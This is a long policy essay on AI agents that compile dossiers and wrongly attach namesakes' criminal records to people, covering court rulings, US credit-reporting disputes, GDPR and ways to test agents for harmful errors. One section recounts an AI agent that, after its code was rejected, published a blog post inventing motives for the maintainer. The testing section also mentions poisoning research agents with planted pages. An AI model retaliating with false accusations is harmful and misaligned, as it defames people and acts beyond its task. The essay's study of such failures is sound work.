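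The Munich and Georgia rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the legal requirements and the readers were different. A German claimant can get an order to stop a false statement without proving fault, while an American seeking defamation damages usually has to prove at least negligence. Riehl, the reader in the Georgia case, knew the subject and had the document that disproved the answer, whereas the Munich court considered what an average person searching for the shop would believe. An employer who orders a dossier is more like that average person, since employers buy dossiers to avoid doing the research themselves.

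A closer parallel to the caretaker's case never reached a ruling on the merits. Microsoft's Bing had merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Leon Battle, who went to prison for trying to join the Taliban. The educator sued in 2023, but the following year a federal judge sent the case to private arbitration under Microsoft's terms of use. The case therefore set no precedent for others with a notorious namesake.

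### Treating the agent's report as an employee's

Under American rules, a subject's rights depend on which company wrote the dossier and what the reader meant to do with it. A simpler principle would hold whoever runs the agent responsible for its report, as if an employee had written it. The argument for this principle has four premises.

1. A person harmed by a false dossier should be able to get an explanation, a correction and compensation from a party that could reasonably have prevented the harm.
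2. The operator can usually prevent it most cheaply, because it chooses the sources, the identifiers and the checks, and decides whether to release the dossier.
3. If one of its employees had written the same dossier, the operator would have to answer for it, even if no manager saw the mistake coming.
4. Replacing the employee with an agent changes neither the harm to the subject nor the operator's control over what it releases.

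The first premise leaves some victims without a remedy. A careful investigator could also have mistaken one Fraase twin for the other, given what the court's file contained. The principle would then excuse the operator, as the FCRA does. It is therefore stricter than a warning label but does not make operators liable for every error.

Even critics of the Eightfold suit accept much of the second premise. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues against treating software as a reporting agency because "responsibility follows control, not code". That principle supports a software maker whose customers make the choices, but it counts against a company that selects the sources and runs the agent itself. With a general chatbot, control is split between the user, who decides whom to look up, and the chatbot's maker, who decides how the agent searches.

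Employment law already supports the third premise, and a court has applied a similar idea to hiring software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that the company's screening tools discriminate by age, race and disability. In July 2024 the judge let them sue Workday as an agent of the employers that use its tools. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* explains her reasoning that employers cannot escape liability by handing a function such as hiring to someone else. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that most of the claims survived another motion to dismiss in June 2026. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminated, but its reasoning about delegation could apply equally to claims about accuracy.

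The fourth premise is the most disputable. In law, it often matters what a writer knew, and an agent's knowledge is hard to attribute to anyone. Suppose an agent records in its log that the story about the burglar gives no age, but then reports the conviction as the caretaker's without qualification. An employee who did that would be reckless. If the operator can plead that no human read the log, it gains a defence it would not have had with human staff. Treating the log's contents as the operator's own knowledge would remove that defence, but it might also tempt operators to keep shorter logs unless the law required full records.

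### Warnings, foresight and cost

Operators can point to their warnings about mistakes, which can affect what a careful reader believes, as in the Walters case. But the subject never agreed to the warning and may never see it. The warning also leaves the checking to a user who often has less information than the operator. A warning that the date of birth was missing would give the user something to act on, but a general notice that AI can make mistakes does not help the user tell the right records from the wrong ones.

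Developers say, correctly, that they cannot foresee every output. An employer can't foresee every mistake its staff will make either, but it can predict roughly how many there will be. First Advantage could not have known which applicants it would confuse with a stranger, but its own corrections showed that it had done so at least once in every 262 reports. An operator with thousands of dossiers can estimate its own rate of such errors by checking a sample.

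This reply works better against operators than against the developer of a general model, who doesn't know what people will ask or how others will build the model into their products. The Georgia court refused to treat OpenAI as negligent simply for releasing a system that could make mistakes. A developer could reasonably have lighter duties, such as testing the model on people with common names and telling operators how often it attaches records to the wrong person.

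The objection about cost depends on the error rate. If an operator paid $1,000 for every wrong-person report, at First Advantage's confirmed rate of one in 262, the payments would average $3.82 per report, which is within the $1 to $4 that Lermen and colleagues spent on each profile their agent investigated. An employer would probably pay the extra $3.82, but the operator of a free chatbot might stop it from answering questions about private individuals. A tool that was wrong about one person in ten would cost its operator $100 per report, and should lose most of its customers.

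Liability for procedural violations is more worrying for operators because it does not shrink as accuracy improves. National Law Review puts the FCRA's statutory damages at $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation. A platform that sold reports on 100,000 applicants without the required steps could owe $10 million to $100 million, even if every report was correct. That is a reason to make the procedures clear in advance, which the withdrawn circular partly did.

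Operators might also respond to strict duties by leaving out genuine convictions whenever they had any doubt. Some employers would then hire people they would otherwise have rejected. But an operator could often avoid this by asking for another identifier, which does much less harm than omitting a genuine conviction or reporting someone else's.

The Munich judges considered a version of the same objection. German courts had not required search engines to check every page, because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The judges found that AI summaries were not indispensable in that way, since ordinary links already make the web searchable. They also found that Google had not shown that liability would make AI in search impossible. Dossiers are no more indispensable than summaries, and the American screening industry has grown under an accuracy duty for more than fifty years.

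### Agents without a known operator

The principle works only if someone can find the operator. In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the change because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his own position.

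The post was an unsolicited report on Shambaugh, written from web research, that mixed real details with invented motives. He worried on his blog that an employer might one day ask an AI system about him and get the accusations back. If that happened, the employer's agent would be citing a real page about the right person, so both a source check and an identity check would pass.

Nobody knew at first who had set the agent up. Shambaugh reported that the agent later posted an apology, and that a person claiming to be the operator contacted him anonymously and described the project as an experiment run with little supervision. He got some explanation and a partial correction, but to get compensation he would have needed the operator's name, because a court cannot order an unidentified person to pay.

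In such a case the companies involved become more important. The website that hosts the post can remove it, although American law generally protects hosts from liability for what others publish. A company that sells access to the model can close the account and usually holds payment details, which a court could order it to disclose. Much as with anonymous posts by people, a claimant would first sue an unnamed defendant and then seek the account records.

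This route fails if the operator runs a downloaded open model on a private computer, because no model company then has an account to close or a customer to name. The remaining lead would be the website or email service where the agent registered, and an operator could use false details there too. A rule requiring agents to register under an accountable person's name would help with operators who obey it, and would give websites a reason to refuse agents that aren't registered that way. If the operator ignored the rule and couldn't be traced, the subject could ask hosts and search engines to remove the material, but would have no one to claim compensation from.

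## How people learn of errors and dispute them

The subject of a wrong dossier needs to know that it exists, see what it says, and have the correction reach everyone who received the dossier. A right to correct errors is useless to people who do not know that anyone has checked them. Ashley MacIsaac learned of the false claims about him only because his hosts cancelled a concert, and he had no way to find out which other venues had read them.

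American law gives job applicants all three in principle, but its deadlines are better suited to a credit file, which lasts for years, than to a job opening, which an employer may fill within a week.

### One applicant's timetable

Suppose a screening firm's report reaches the school on Monday 2 March 2026 and lists the burglary as Mr Turner's. When a firm reports public records for a hiring decision, the FCRA lets it either tell the applicant at the same time or keep strict procedures to ensure that the records are complete and up to date. If the firm chose to rely on strict procedures, Mr Turner hears nothing from it.

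Before the school rejects him because of the report, it must give him a copy and a written description of his rights, according to the text of the Act reprinted by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher. The Act does not set how long an employer must then wait, but five business days is common. If the school rejects him, another section of the U.S. Code requires it to send a second notice telling him that he can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute it.

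If he disputes the burglary the day after the first notice, these are the latest dates the dispute section of the U.S. Code allows the firm, alongside the school's decision.

| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 3 March | The school sends him the report and his rights |
| Wednesday 4 March | The firm receives his dispute |
| Monday 9 March | Last day for the firm to take a fast route, by deleting the entry and telephoning him |
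| Tuesday 10 March | Last day for the firm to tell whoever supplied the record; the school hires someone else |
| Thursday 2 April | The 30-day reinvestigation ends |
| Thursday 9 April | Last day to send him the result and a corrected report |
| Friday 24 April | Last day for the result if he sent more evidence and the firm took 15 extra days |

The ordinary dispute process ends 23 days after the school has filled the post. The fast process would end a day before the post is filled and spares the firm some paperwork, but the firm does not have to use it. Comparing a court file with an application might take 15 minutes, so whether the dispute is resolved in time depends mostly on how long it waits in a queue.

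The reinvestigation is free, and the firm must consider all the relevant information Mr Turner sends. It must delete or change an entry that is wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify. The last condition helps him, because a court index without a date of birth is not enough to verify that he is the burglar. But the firm has to check whether the 2014 conviction is his, not only whether it is recorded accurately.

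If the dispute fails, he can add a short statement to his file, and later reports that contain the burglary must mark it as disputed. If it succeeds, the firm sends him the corrected report but has to tell the school only if he asks. He can ask the firm to notify any employer that received a report in the previous two years and any other recipient from the previous six months. He can find out who they were by requesting his file, which must list them.

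Other screening firms may have the same error on file. In its 2024 opinion, since withdrawn, the CFPB warned that a correction at one company may not carry over to the hundreds of others, or to the businesses that sell them data. Firms that only combine other agencies' reports have 20 days to fix an error they made, but can pass any other dispute back to the agency that supplied the data.

The FCRA also limits lawsuits by people who learn of an error through its disclosures. Unless someone acted with malice, they generally cannot sue the firm, the employer or the record's supplier for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence, and have to rely on the FCRA itself.

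### Eight minutes at TaskUs

A suit filed on 20 November 2026 against TaskUs, an outsourcing company, concerns the pause between the first notice and the rejection. Romero (2026) gives the applicant's account in *Worker sues TaskUs over alleged eight-minute background check axe*. He applied on 29 August and received an offer on 1 September. First Advantage, which had been sued over wrong-person reports a decade earlier, finished his background check on 5 September and sent it to TaskUs.

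On 7 September, at 3:43 p.m., First Advantage sent the applicant the notice that should come before a rejection. At 3:51 p.m., a TaskUs coordinator withdrew the offer. Seven minutes later he asked to discuss the report, and the coordinator replied that management had reviewed it the previous week and decided against him. He received a reminder about the first notice the next day and the formal rejection notice on 12 September. The complaint calls both "sham notices" and alleges that TaskUs never gave him a copy of the report before withdrawing the offer.

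No court has ruled on these allegations. The applicant offered evidence of his rehabilitation, which suggests that at least part of the record was his own. The suit therefore concerns the time he had to respond rather than matching, but a person with a false match would have had the same eight minutes, too little time to obtain a court file. The notices allegedly went out on their own schedule after the decision, so an employer could document every required message without ever giving an applicant a chance to change the outcome.

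The complaint estimates that at least 2,000 people were affected. At one violation per person, the company, which has about 60,000 employees, would face between $200,000 and $2 million in statutory damages under the FCRA, before punitive damages.

Other applicants make similar claims. Romero's *Applicant alleges Lowe's pulled his offer over an unseen background check* (2026) and *Applicant accuses SpartanNash of pulling job offer over unseen background check* (2026) cover two suits from the same month. In a third case, a worker alleges that her employer told her to leave the day it received a report that listed the same charges twice (Romero, *Class action accuses HR-Revolution of inaccurate employee background reporting*, 2026). Lawsuits cannot show how common this is, partly because applicants who never receive a notice are unlikely to sue.

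### How well disputes work

People who dispute a screening firm's report often get it changed. First Advantage revised 82% of the reports that people disputed between 2010 and 2013, but the corrections came too late for Richard Williams.

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against the credit bureau Equifax describes a system that handled about 765,000 disputes a month. For most disputes about debts, Equifax reduced the complaint to one or two numeric codes, sometimes with a line of text, and sent these to the company that had supplied the data. The company replied with a two-digit code, and Equifax usually applied the answer without review, even if the consumer's documents contradicted it.

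People who disputed information online could choose from less than a quarter of the dispute codes, and Equifax's staff did not look at most of the documents these people uploaded. Some result letters contained both the sentence "The information you disputed has been verified as accurate" and a notice that the item had been deleted. Equifax agreed to reform its dispute process and pay $15 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

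Some errors also came back after Equifax deleted them. Equifax normally kept a hidden trace of a deleted item so that its software could recognise and block the same item later. In some cases it erased the trace too. In others the software failed to block the item because it required certain fields to match almost exactly, so a debt sold to a new collector could return under the new collector's name. Equifax had no code for complaints that an error had reappeared and treated them as new complaints.

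TransUnion had 171 workers handling disputes over 38 million items in 2021, according to ProPublica (2026). If each worked 2,000 hours that year, they had about 32 seconds per item. TransUnion has since added staff but would not say how many.

ProPublica also reports on Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit reports listed her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. The loan's account manager confirmed in writing that she was not responsible. She disputed the debt twice and then complained to the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified it as hers. When she tried again by certified mail, TransUnion sent a postcard saying it did not believe the request came from her. She sued in January 2026.

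Complaints to the CFPB are a rough measure of failed disputes, because most complainants report that they have already tried the company. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports in 2025. Companies closed 40% of those they received with a correction or other non-monetary relief, and 51% with only an explanation. Neither figure is an error rate, because some complaints concern accurate debts and Equifax sometimes deleted items whether or not the supplier had confirmed them.

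ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and under 1% in 2025, while TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. The falls coincided with cuts at the CFPB. Equifax, which was under the new order, showed no similar decline. This suggests that supervision matters, although the order did not specifically cover complaints made through the CFPB, and three companies are a small sample.

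The credit bureaus say many complaints are illegitimate and come from credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries. Complaints have roughly doubled each year since 2023, and the CFPB partly blames language models and AI agents for duplicate and spurious ones. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the agency now directs people to dispute errors with the company first, and has proposed cutting its complaints team by 40% from its size in early 2025.

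Automation can also hurt honest complainants. Mondaq, a legal news service, notes that credit bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, and that people now draft their complaints with ChatGPT. Someone disputing a real error may therefore be mistaken for a customer of a credit repair firm.

The companies and their customers disagree about who has complained before. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of people in the relevant group reported an earlier dispute, but Equifax confirmed about 37% of them and TransUnion about 30%. Some people may have ticked the wrong box, but the CFPB also found that Equifax's records of past disputes were spread across several systems.

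### Disputing an agent's report

Sheppard could point to a stable entry, but an AI agent may write a different report each time someone asks about the same person. Suppose an agent wrongly attributes the burglary to Mr Turner in one run out of five. If he tests it once, he has an 80% chance of seeing a report without the error. If the runs are independent, he would need ten to have an 89% chance of seeing the error at least once.

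Checking a correction takes even more runs. To be 95% confident that the burglary now appears in fewer than 1% of reports, he would need about 300 reports in a row that don't mention it. He also cannot know how the school phrased its request or what details it supplied, and either could change the result.

An operator may have no file to show the person a dossier describes. The FCRA defines a file as the information on a consumer that an agency has "recorded and retained", however the agency stores it. An operator that sells the dossier and deletes its working notes may have little left to disclose or correct. The next customer's request starts a new search, in which the agent can find the same newspaper story and make the same mistake. Equifax created this problem by erasing the traces of deleted items, and an agent that keeps no memory between searches has the same problem with each new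 request.

False claims may also come from the model itself. Its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, contain no entry for a particular person that an engineer could edit. European regulators have not settled what this means for people's rights over their data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so people should direct their requests at the system's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that whether a model contains personal data varies from model to model, depending on how likely it is that someone could extract such data.

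The largest gap in notice concerns private users of chatbots, who may have no duty under the FCRA to notify the subject. A CFPB proposal of December 2024 might have narrowed this gap by treating information as a consumer report whenever the recipient used it for a decision on credit, work or housing, whatever the seller had expected. The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025 (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026, *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update*).

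### Where to make the correction

An operator or a subject can try to correct an error at several points.

| Correction | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the source | Later searches by any agent that reads the amended page | Old copies, and claims that never had a source |
| Delete the entry from a stored profile | Later reports by that operator | Other operators, and the same page when the agent finds it again |
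| Filter the output | Wording that the filter recognises, on one service | Paraphrases, and every other service |
| Retrain the model | What the model writes from memory | Live search results |

Correcting the source is the best remedy if the source is wrong. But the newspaper's account of the burglary is true, so the most Mr Turner can ask is that it add the burglar's age or date of birth. The burglar might object, since this would make his conviction easier to find.

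Filters that block a name are quick but crude. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off its answer instead of printing certain names. Among them were Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, both of whom it had earlier falsely accused. Like TransUnion's terrorist alerts, such a filter treats everyone with the same name as one person. Blocking "Michael Turner" would protect the caretaker but also hide accurate information about a thousand other people in his state. A better filter would block only the link between the caretaker and the burglary, which requires the identifiers that tell the two men apart.

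Retraining is slow and expensive, and the training text may contain no error to correct. The burglary story is accurate, so removing it would delete a true account to prevent a false inference. An invented claim like the one in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint probably has no source text. Training can make a model abstain more often when the evidence is weak, which helps everyone with a common name, but it cannot guarantee that a particular person's error is gone.

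All four also leave the school's copy untouched. Only a message to the school can correct that.

### Rights of access and rectification in Europe

Under the GDPR, an organisation that compiles a dossier from sources other than the subject must normally tell the subject within a month, or when it first passes the data to someone else if that is sooner. A European firm that sold one to the school should therefore have told Mr Turner by the time it delivered the dossier. Exceptions include one for disproportionate effort, which an operator with millions of subjects might try to use.

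He can then ask for a copy of his data and for its source and recipients. In January 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's highest court ruled that people are generally entitled to the recipients' actual names. He can also have inaccurate data corrected, and can require the firm to stop using the data while it checks them. The firm must tell every recipient about the correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Under the FCRA, he would have to ask the firm to tell them.

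The GDPR is no faster, though. The firm has a month to answer him and can take two more if the request is complex, so the school could still have hired somebody else. The GDPR also does not apply to people acting for purely personal reasons, such as a neighbour who looks him up out of curiosity.

The right of access may be hard to enforce against a chatbot. In April 2024 noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking everything about him.

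Regulators can sometimes get results that individuals cannot. Homan is the data protection commissioner of Guernsey, a Channel Island outside the EU with a data protection law similar to the EU's. In *When AI gets it wrong*, he describes a case from Guernsey in which a search engine's AI summary linked a person to someone else's serious crime, largely because they shared a surname. His office approached the company and helped the person contact the authority with jurisdiction over it, and the company eventually corrected the information.

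Homan does not name the company, say how long the correction took, or say whether anyone tried other search terms. MacIsaac's summary reappeared when a newspaper added a town to his name in the search, so one clean result is weak evidence of a correction. In the case Homan describes, it also took two regulators to fix one paragraph, which would be hard to repeat for thousands of people.

### California's rules

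California's rules on automated decisions go further than federal law but leave out much of what a dossier contains. The state's privacy agency completed regulations in September 2025 on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and health care. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. They will have to notify people before using it, explain on request how it reached its result, and in many cases let people opt out.

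A recruiter who reads an agent's dossier, understands its limits and has the power to disregard it probably falls outside these rules. That makes sense for rules about automated decisions, but a false match can also mislead a human recruiter. The rules cover only businesses above a certain size, so public schools are exempt. The privacy law behind them excludes much publicly available information, such as court records, as well as activity that the FCRA already regulates.

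California's rules on data brokers focus on deletion. Since January 2026 residents have been able to use a state website to send one deletion request to every registered broker, and brokers had to start processing these requests on 1 August. Public records are exempt here too, which could make matters worse for Mr Turner. A broker might delete his old addresses, which help to show that he is not the burglar, but keep the record of the burglar's conviction.

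In California, an employer that gathers public records about a job applicant, such as arrests or convictions, without using a screening agency must generally give the applicant a copy within seven days. Applicants can waive this right, but an employer that rejects someone because of the records must provide them anyway. The law was not written for AI, but it applies to an employer who finds a court record with a chatbot. Applicants must rely on the employer's honesty, since they have no other way of knowing that the search took place.

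### A log of every claim

An operator could make its agent's reports easier to dispute by recording each claim as the agent makes it. The entry for the burglary might look like this after a successful dispute.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | Dossier 20418, claim 7 |
| Claim as written | Convicted of burglary in 2014 |
| Source | Court index, with the case number, the passage and the date the agent opened it |
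| Identifiers that agree | First name, surname |
| Identifiers that are missing | Date of birth |
| Identifiers that conflict | Address |
| Sent to | The school, 2 March 2026 |
| Outcome | Disputed 4 March, removed 5 March, record belongs to another man |

The log keeps the text the school received, so Mr Turner can dispute that text even if the agent would write something different today. The reference number lets him identify the claim without describing it in codes. It would also help the operator tell real disputes from mass-produced ones, since only someone with the dossier would know the number.

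A person or a different system should review the dispute, because models tend to accept their own errors. Software could grant the clearest disputes alone, for example when the court file gives a different date of birth. Only a person should be able to refuse a dispute, after comparing the court file with the application. If each review cost $10 and people disputed one report in 200, the rate at First Advantage, reviews would add 5 cents to the cost of each report. Clear notices would probably bring more disputes, but even ten times as many would add only 50 cents.

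The operator must then stop the error from returning. Blocking one web address would fail if the agent found the story in another newspaper, as Equifax's blocks failed when a debt changed hands. The operator should instead record in the log that the burglar and the applicant are different men, and the agent should check the log before it attaches any record about the burglar to the applicant's dossier.

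Past recipients should hear of a correction without the subject having to ask. One good reason for the FCRA's present rule, under which the subject must ask, is that a message about a deleted burglary may draw attention to an accusation the recipient had missed. The operator could send a replacement dossier unless the subject declines. Better still, it could show the subject the dossier before the customer sees it. If First Advantage had sent its report to the TaskUs applicant on 5 September and to the company a week later, nobody could have rejected him within eight minutes of the notice. Employers who want to hire quickly would dislike the delay, and some would choose a firm that did not impose one.

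### The log as a store of sensitive data

A claim log collects accusations about named people, including false ones, along with the dates of birth and addresses needed to check those accusations. To distinguish the two Michael Turners, it must also hold details of the burglar, who never applied to the school. Criminals could steal the log, and police or litigants could demand it. The Equifax breach of 2017 exposed the data of about 147 million people, many of whom had never dealt with the company directly.

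But deleting the log would not remove the accusation from the school's files, and it would remove the evidence Mr Turner needs to show where the claim came from. Some employers already have to keep such records. Since October 2025, California's civil rights rules have required them to retain data from automated hiring systems for four years. The operator can reduce the danger of keeping the log by storing a link and a short passage instead of whole pages, encrypting the identifiers, and barring its agents from using the log to write new dossiers, except to check for blocked matches.

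The objection is much stronger for private searches. Someone who has left a violent partner may want to know whether he has been released from prison, and notifying him of her search would put her in danger. A permanent record of who looked up whom would put her at risk even if nobody sent a notice. General chatbots should therefore not have to log and announce every question about a person. They could still let people ask what the system currently writes about them and report errors. The company would have to confirm each person's identity first, because otherwise anyone could obtain Mr Turner's dossier by claiming to be him.

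For firms that sell dossiers used in decisions about jobs or homes, a log's benefit outweighs its risk if they delete it on time. The FCRA lets people sue until two years after they discover a violation or five years after it happened, whichever comes first. After five years the firm could delete the passages and the list of recipients, and keep only a coded entry that stops its agents from attaching the burglary to him again.

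## Tests that find harmful errors before use

A dispute can correct a wrong dossier, but often only after the school has hired somebody else. An operator that tests its agent on people whose histories it already knows can catch some errors before a customer relies on them. General tests of research agents would miss many of these errors. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), for example, grades a report on whether the evidence supports it, whether it is consistent across sources, and whether it completes the task. A report that describes the burglar fully and accurately but is filed under the caretaker's name could score well on all three.

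### Counting harm instead of accuracy

A harmful error is one that could cause the subject to lose a job, a home, money, liberty, safety or reputation. A tester counts these errors by splitting each dossier into separate claims, checking each claim against the subject's known history, and grading the wrong ones by severity. Average accuracy is a poor substitute because a wrong graduation year lowers it as much as a falsely reported conviction does.

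The table below compares two invented agents that each wrote 1,000 dossiers of 20 claims. A mild error, such as a wrong graduation year, counts 1 point. A moderate error, such as attributing a stranger's unpaid debt to the subject, counts 5, and a severe error, such as attributing a stranger's criminal conviction to the subject, counts 25.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 98% | 99% |
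| Mild errors | 380 | 120 |
| Moderate errors | 15 | 20 |
| Severe errors | 5 | 60 |
| Harmful errors (moderate or severe) per dossier | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Severity points per dossier | 0.58 | 1.72 |

Agent B makes half as many errors as Agent A but four times as many harmful ones. How heavily to weight severe errors is a matter of judgement, but Agent A scores better whenever a severe error counts for at least five mild ones. A tester should also report how many dossiers contain a harmful error, because sixty severe errors could affect 60 people or mostly affect one, like the man whose background check had 78 charges wrongly added.

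Medical researchers already score AI advice by the severity of its errors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for which 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions in 100 real consultations, with severe errors given more weight than mild ones. Depending on the AI system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, even though such models do very well on tests of medical knowledge.

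Raters have to agree on how harmful each error is. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians labelled errors with the World Health Organization's harm levels, and the researchers used the more severe label when two clinicians disagreed. Dossier testers could adopt the same rule with raters who know how employers and landlords read reports. Leaving the grading to a single language model would be risky because models' scores can differ widely. In *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), several models graded the same medical answers. One model's scores for social harm were about twice the group's average, and another's scores for informational harm were 0.40 times the average.

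Raters should grade what a reader would conclude from a claim, even if its wording is literally true. By that standard, TransUnion's alert about Sergio Ramirez was a severe error.

Missed records need a separate score. *IatroBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, grades harmful statements on one scale and omitted critical advice on another. In a dossier, a false conviction harms the subject, while a missed one can harm people the customer is responsible for, like the disabled man in Boston whose carer had six felony convictions. If one total combined the two scores, an agent could make up for false accusations by finding more true records.

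Wu and colleagues also scored a doctor who does nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. The equivalent for dossiers is a blank report, which never accuses anyone falsely but misses every real record. A tester can use it to judge whether the real records an agent finds outweigh the false accusations it makes.

### Test designs

No single test covers every kind of harmful error.

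| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects whose namesakes have serious records | Strangers' convictions in the dossier | Errors about people with rare names |
| Subjects with no record | False matches and fabricated records | Failure to find real records |
| Planted false pages | Trust in unreliable sources | Confusion over true pages about someone else |
| Repeated runs on one subject | Errors that appear only in some runs | Errors that depend on who the subject is |
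| Results split by surname and publicity | High error rates that an average hides | Differences between groups that nobody separated |
| Consenting subjects who check their own dossiers | Errors that only the subject would notice | Errors about people who would never volunteer |

To test whether an agent confuses people who share a name, the tester finds pairs like the two Michael Turners, one a caretaker and the other a convicted burglar. The tester gives the agent the caretaker's details and counts a severe error if the burglary appears in the dossier. The tester then orders a dossier on the burglar, which should include the conviction. This second test catches agents that pass the first only because they never report convictions.

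OpenSanctions Pairs, by Smith and colleagues, includes about 81,000 pairs of personal records that analysts or their software judged to describe different people. A tester could use these pairs to check the matching step but not the search. Precision falls when most candidate records belong to strangers, so the tester should let the agent search the web, or a saved copy of it with a realistic number of strangers' records.

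Agents can tell namesakes apart if the subject has left enough evidence. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) describes an agent writing a biography of Christos P. Panagopoulos, a former Greek ambassador to Washington. A plain search for the name mainly brought up a physicist. The agent ran 20 rounds of searches, which returned 245 results. It used the ambassador's middle initial, birthplace, legal education and career dates to choose 25 sources, none of which concerned the physicist. The biography's precision was 1.00. This is one chosen case, and a career diplomat leaves far more identifying detail than a school caretaker.

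One test is to compile dossiers on people who have never faced a criminal charge. Any charge in such a dossier is an error, so scoring takes little expert judgement. Lageson and Stewart's sample could not be used for this test because everyone in it had a record. A tester could recruit people with clean official files or use synthetic people. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *ProfileFoundry*, published profiles of 100,000 synthetic adults from eight countries or regions, whose employers, households, relatives and life events are consistent with one another.

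If an agent searches the live web for a synthetic person, every record it attaches must be wrong, because that person does not exist. The tester would have to choose the names carefully, since Selvam and Ghosh do not claim that their dataset reflects a real population. The agent would also collect information about real people with those names, so the tester should delete the agent's notes afterwards.

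**Planted pages.** The tester adds a false page, such as a forum post accusing the subject of theft, to a saved set of search results. The tester should read the agent's notes as well as its report. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) explains that several research agents store interim findings and write their reports from them, so a false claim may remain in the notes even if one report omits it. Nobody should post such a page about a real person on the open web, where other agents could find it.

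Running the same request several times shows how much the report changes. The tester should also change details that ought to make no difference, such as the wording of the school's request. Wu and colleagues made such changes to create 1,000 variants of their 100 cases, and every system they tested did worse on the variants.

A harm rate depends on the cases as well as the agent, so testers should report results separately for each kind of case. In *No-Harm-Jury*, graders marked 13.4% of one model's answers as critical on one set of medical questions and 2.9% on another. For dossiers, a tester could divide people into four groups, by whether their surname is common or rare and whether a lot or a little has been published about them. The caretaker is in what is probably the hardest group, people with a common surname and little published about them.

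Testers can ask consenting subjects to check their own dossiers, since a subject can spot an address or a sister that isn't theirs when a database may not show the error. Some subjects will deny true records, so testers should also compare each dossier with the subject's official file, as Lageson and Stewart did. Volunteers are hard to find and tend to be unusual, which limits the published studies of this kind.

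A tester should keep some cases private. Wu and colleagues trained two models on the public cases in their test, and both scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. The risk of inflated scores is greater with dossiers, because an agent could find a published answer key by searching for the subject's name.

### Published tests of agents on people

*PeopleSearchBench* (2026) tests tools that look for people who fit a description. Its 119 queries, in four languages, cover recruitment, sales prospects, experts and online influencers. A typical query might ask for senior machine-learning engineers at Google in the San Francisco Bay Area. A language model splits the query into criteria, here the role, the employer and the place, and searches the web to check whether each person the tool returns meets them.

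The overall score is an average of three measures, each out of 100: how well the people fit, how many suitable people the tool finds, and how usable their profiles are.

| Tool | Overall score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lessie | 65.2 | 8.2% |
| Exa | 55.0 | 18.4% |
| Claude Code | 46.0 | 16.8% |
| Juicebox | 45.8 | 24.6% |

The team behind Lessie, the winning tool, built the benchmark with researchers at McGill University and the University of Manitoba. There are some safeguards against bias. The checking model was not shown which tool had returned a person, its judgements agreed well with those of two human annotators, and the queries and code are public. The paper dates the tests to January 2025, although it names models released later.

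In *PeopleSearchBench*, a false positive is a person who does not fit the description. One query asked for senior product managers at financial technology start-ups in Singapore, and Juicebox returned a manager at a traditional bank. That wastes a recruiter's time, but everything in the manager's profile may be true. In a wrongful accusation, the tool finds the right person but attaches someone else's history to them. *PeopleSearchBench* does not test for this error, and its web check might count a namesake's page as evidence.

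*Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, a University of California, San Diego, study by Lin, Pi and colleagues, comes closer to compiling a dossier. The researchers gave an agent only a person's name and had it write a cited profile from public sources. All ten subjects had consented, and the paper describes them as members of the research team. A human analyst profiled the same people, and the subjects settled disputed facts.

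| Method | Correct claims | Known facts found | Fields with contradictions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 81% | 73% | 18% | 1.5 hours |
| Agent without the step that merges duplicates and resolves conflicts | 67% | 70% | 42% | 2 hours |
| Human analyst | 95% | 93% | 0% | 4.2 hours |

The agent was nearly three times as fast as the analyst, but its claims were almost four times as likely to be wrong. In one profile, it found conflicting traces of several American and European universities and did not resolve them. Records of another person with the same name could produce the same conflict. The agent also listed a connection to a start-up based on a single repost, though it marked this as low confidence.

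Ten subjects are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, and the study did not grade errors by severity. It also excluded data brokers and relied mainly on professional profiles and institutional pages, so the agent had little chance of finding a crime, whether committed by the subject or by a stranger.

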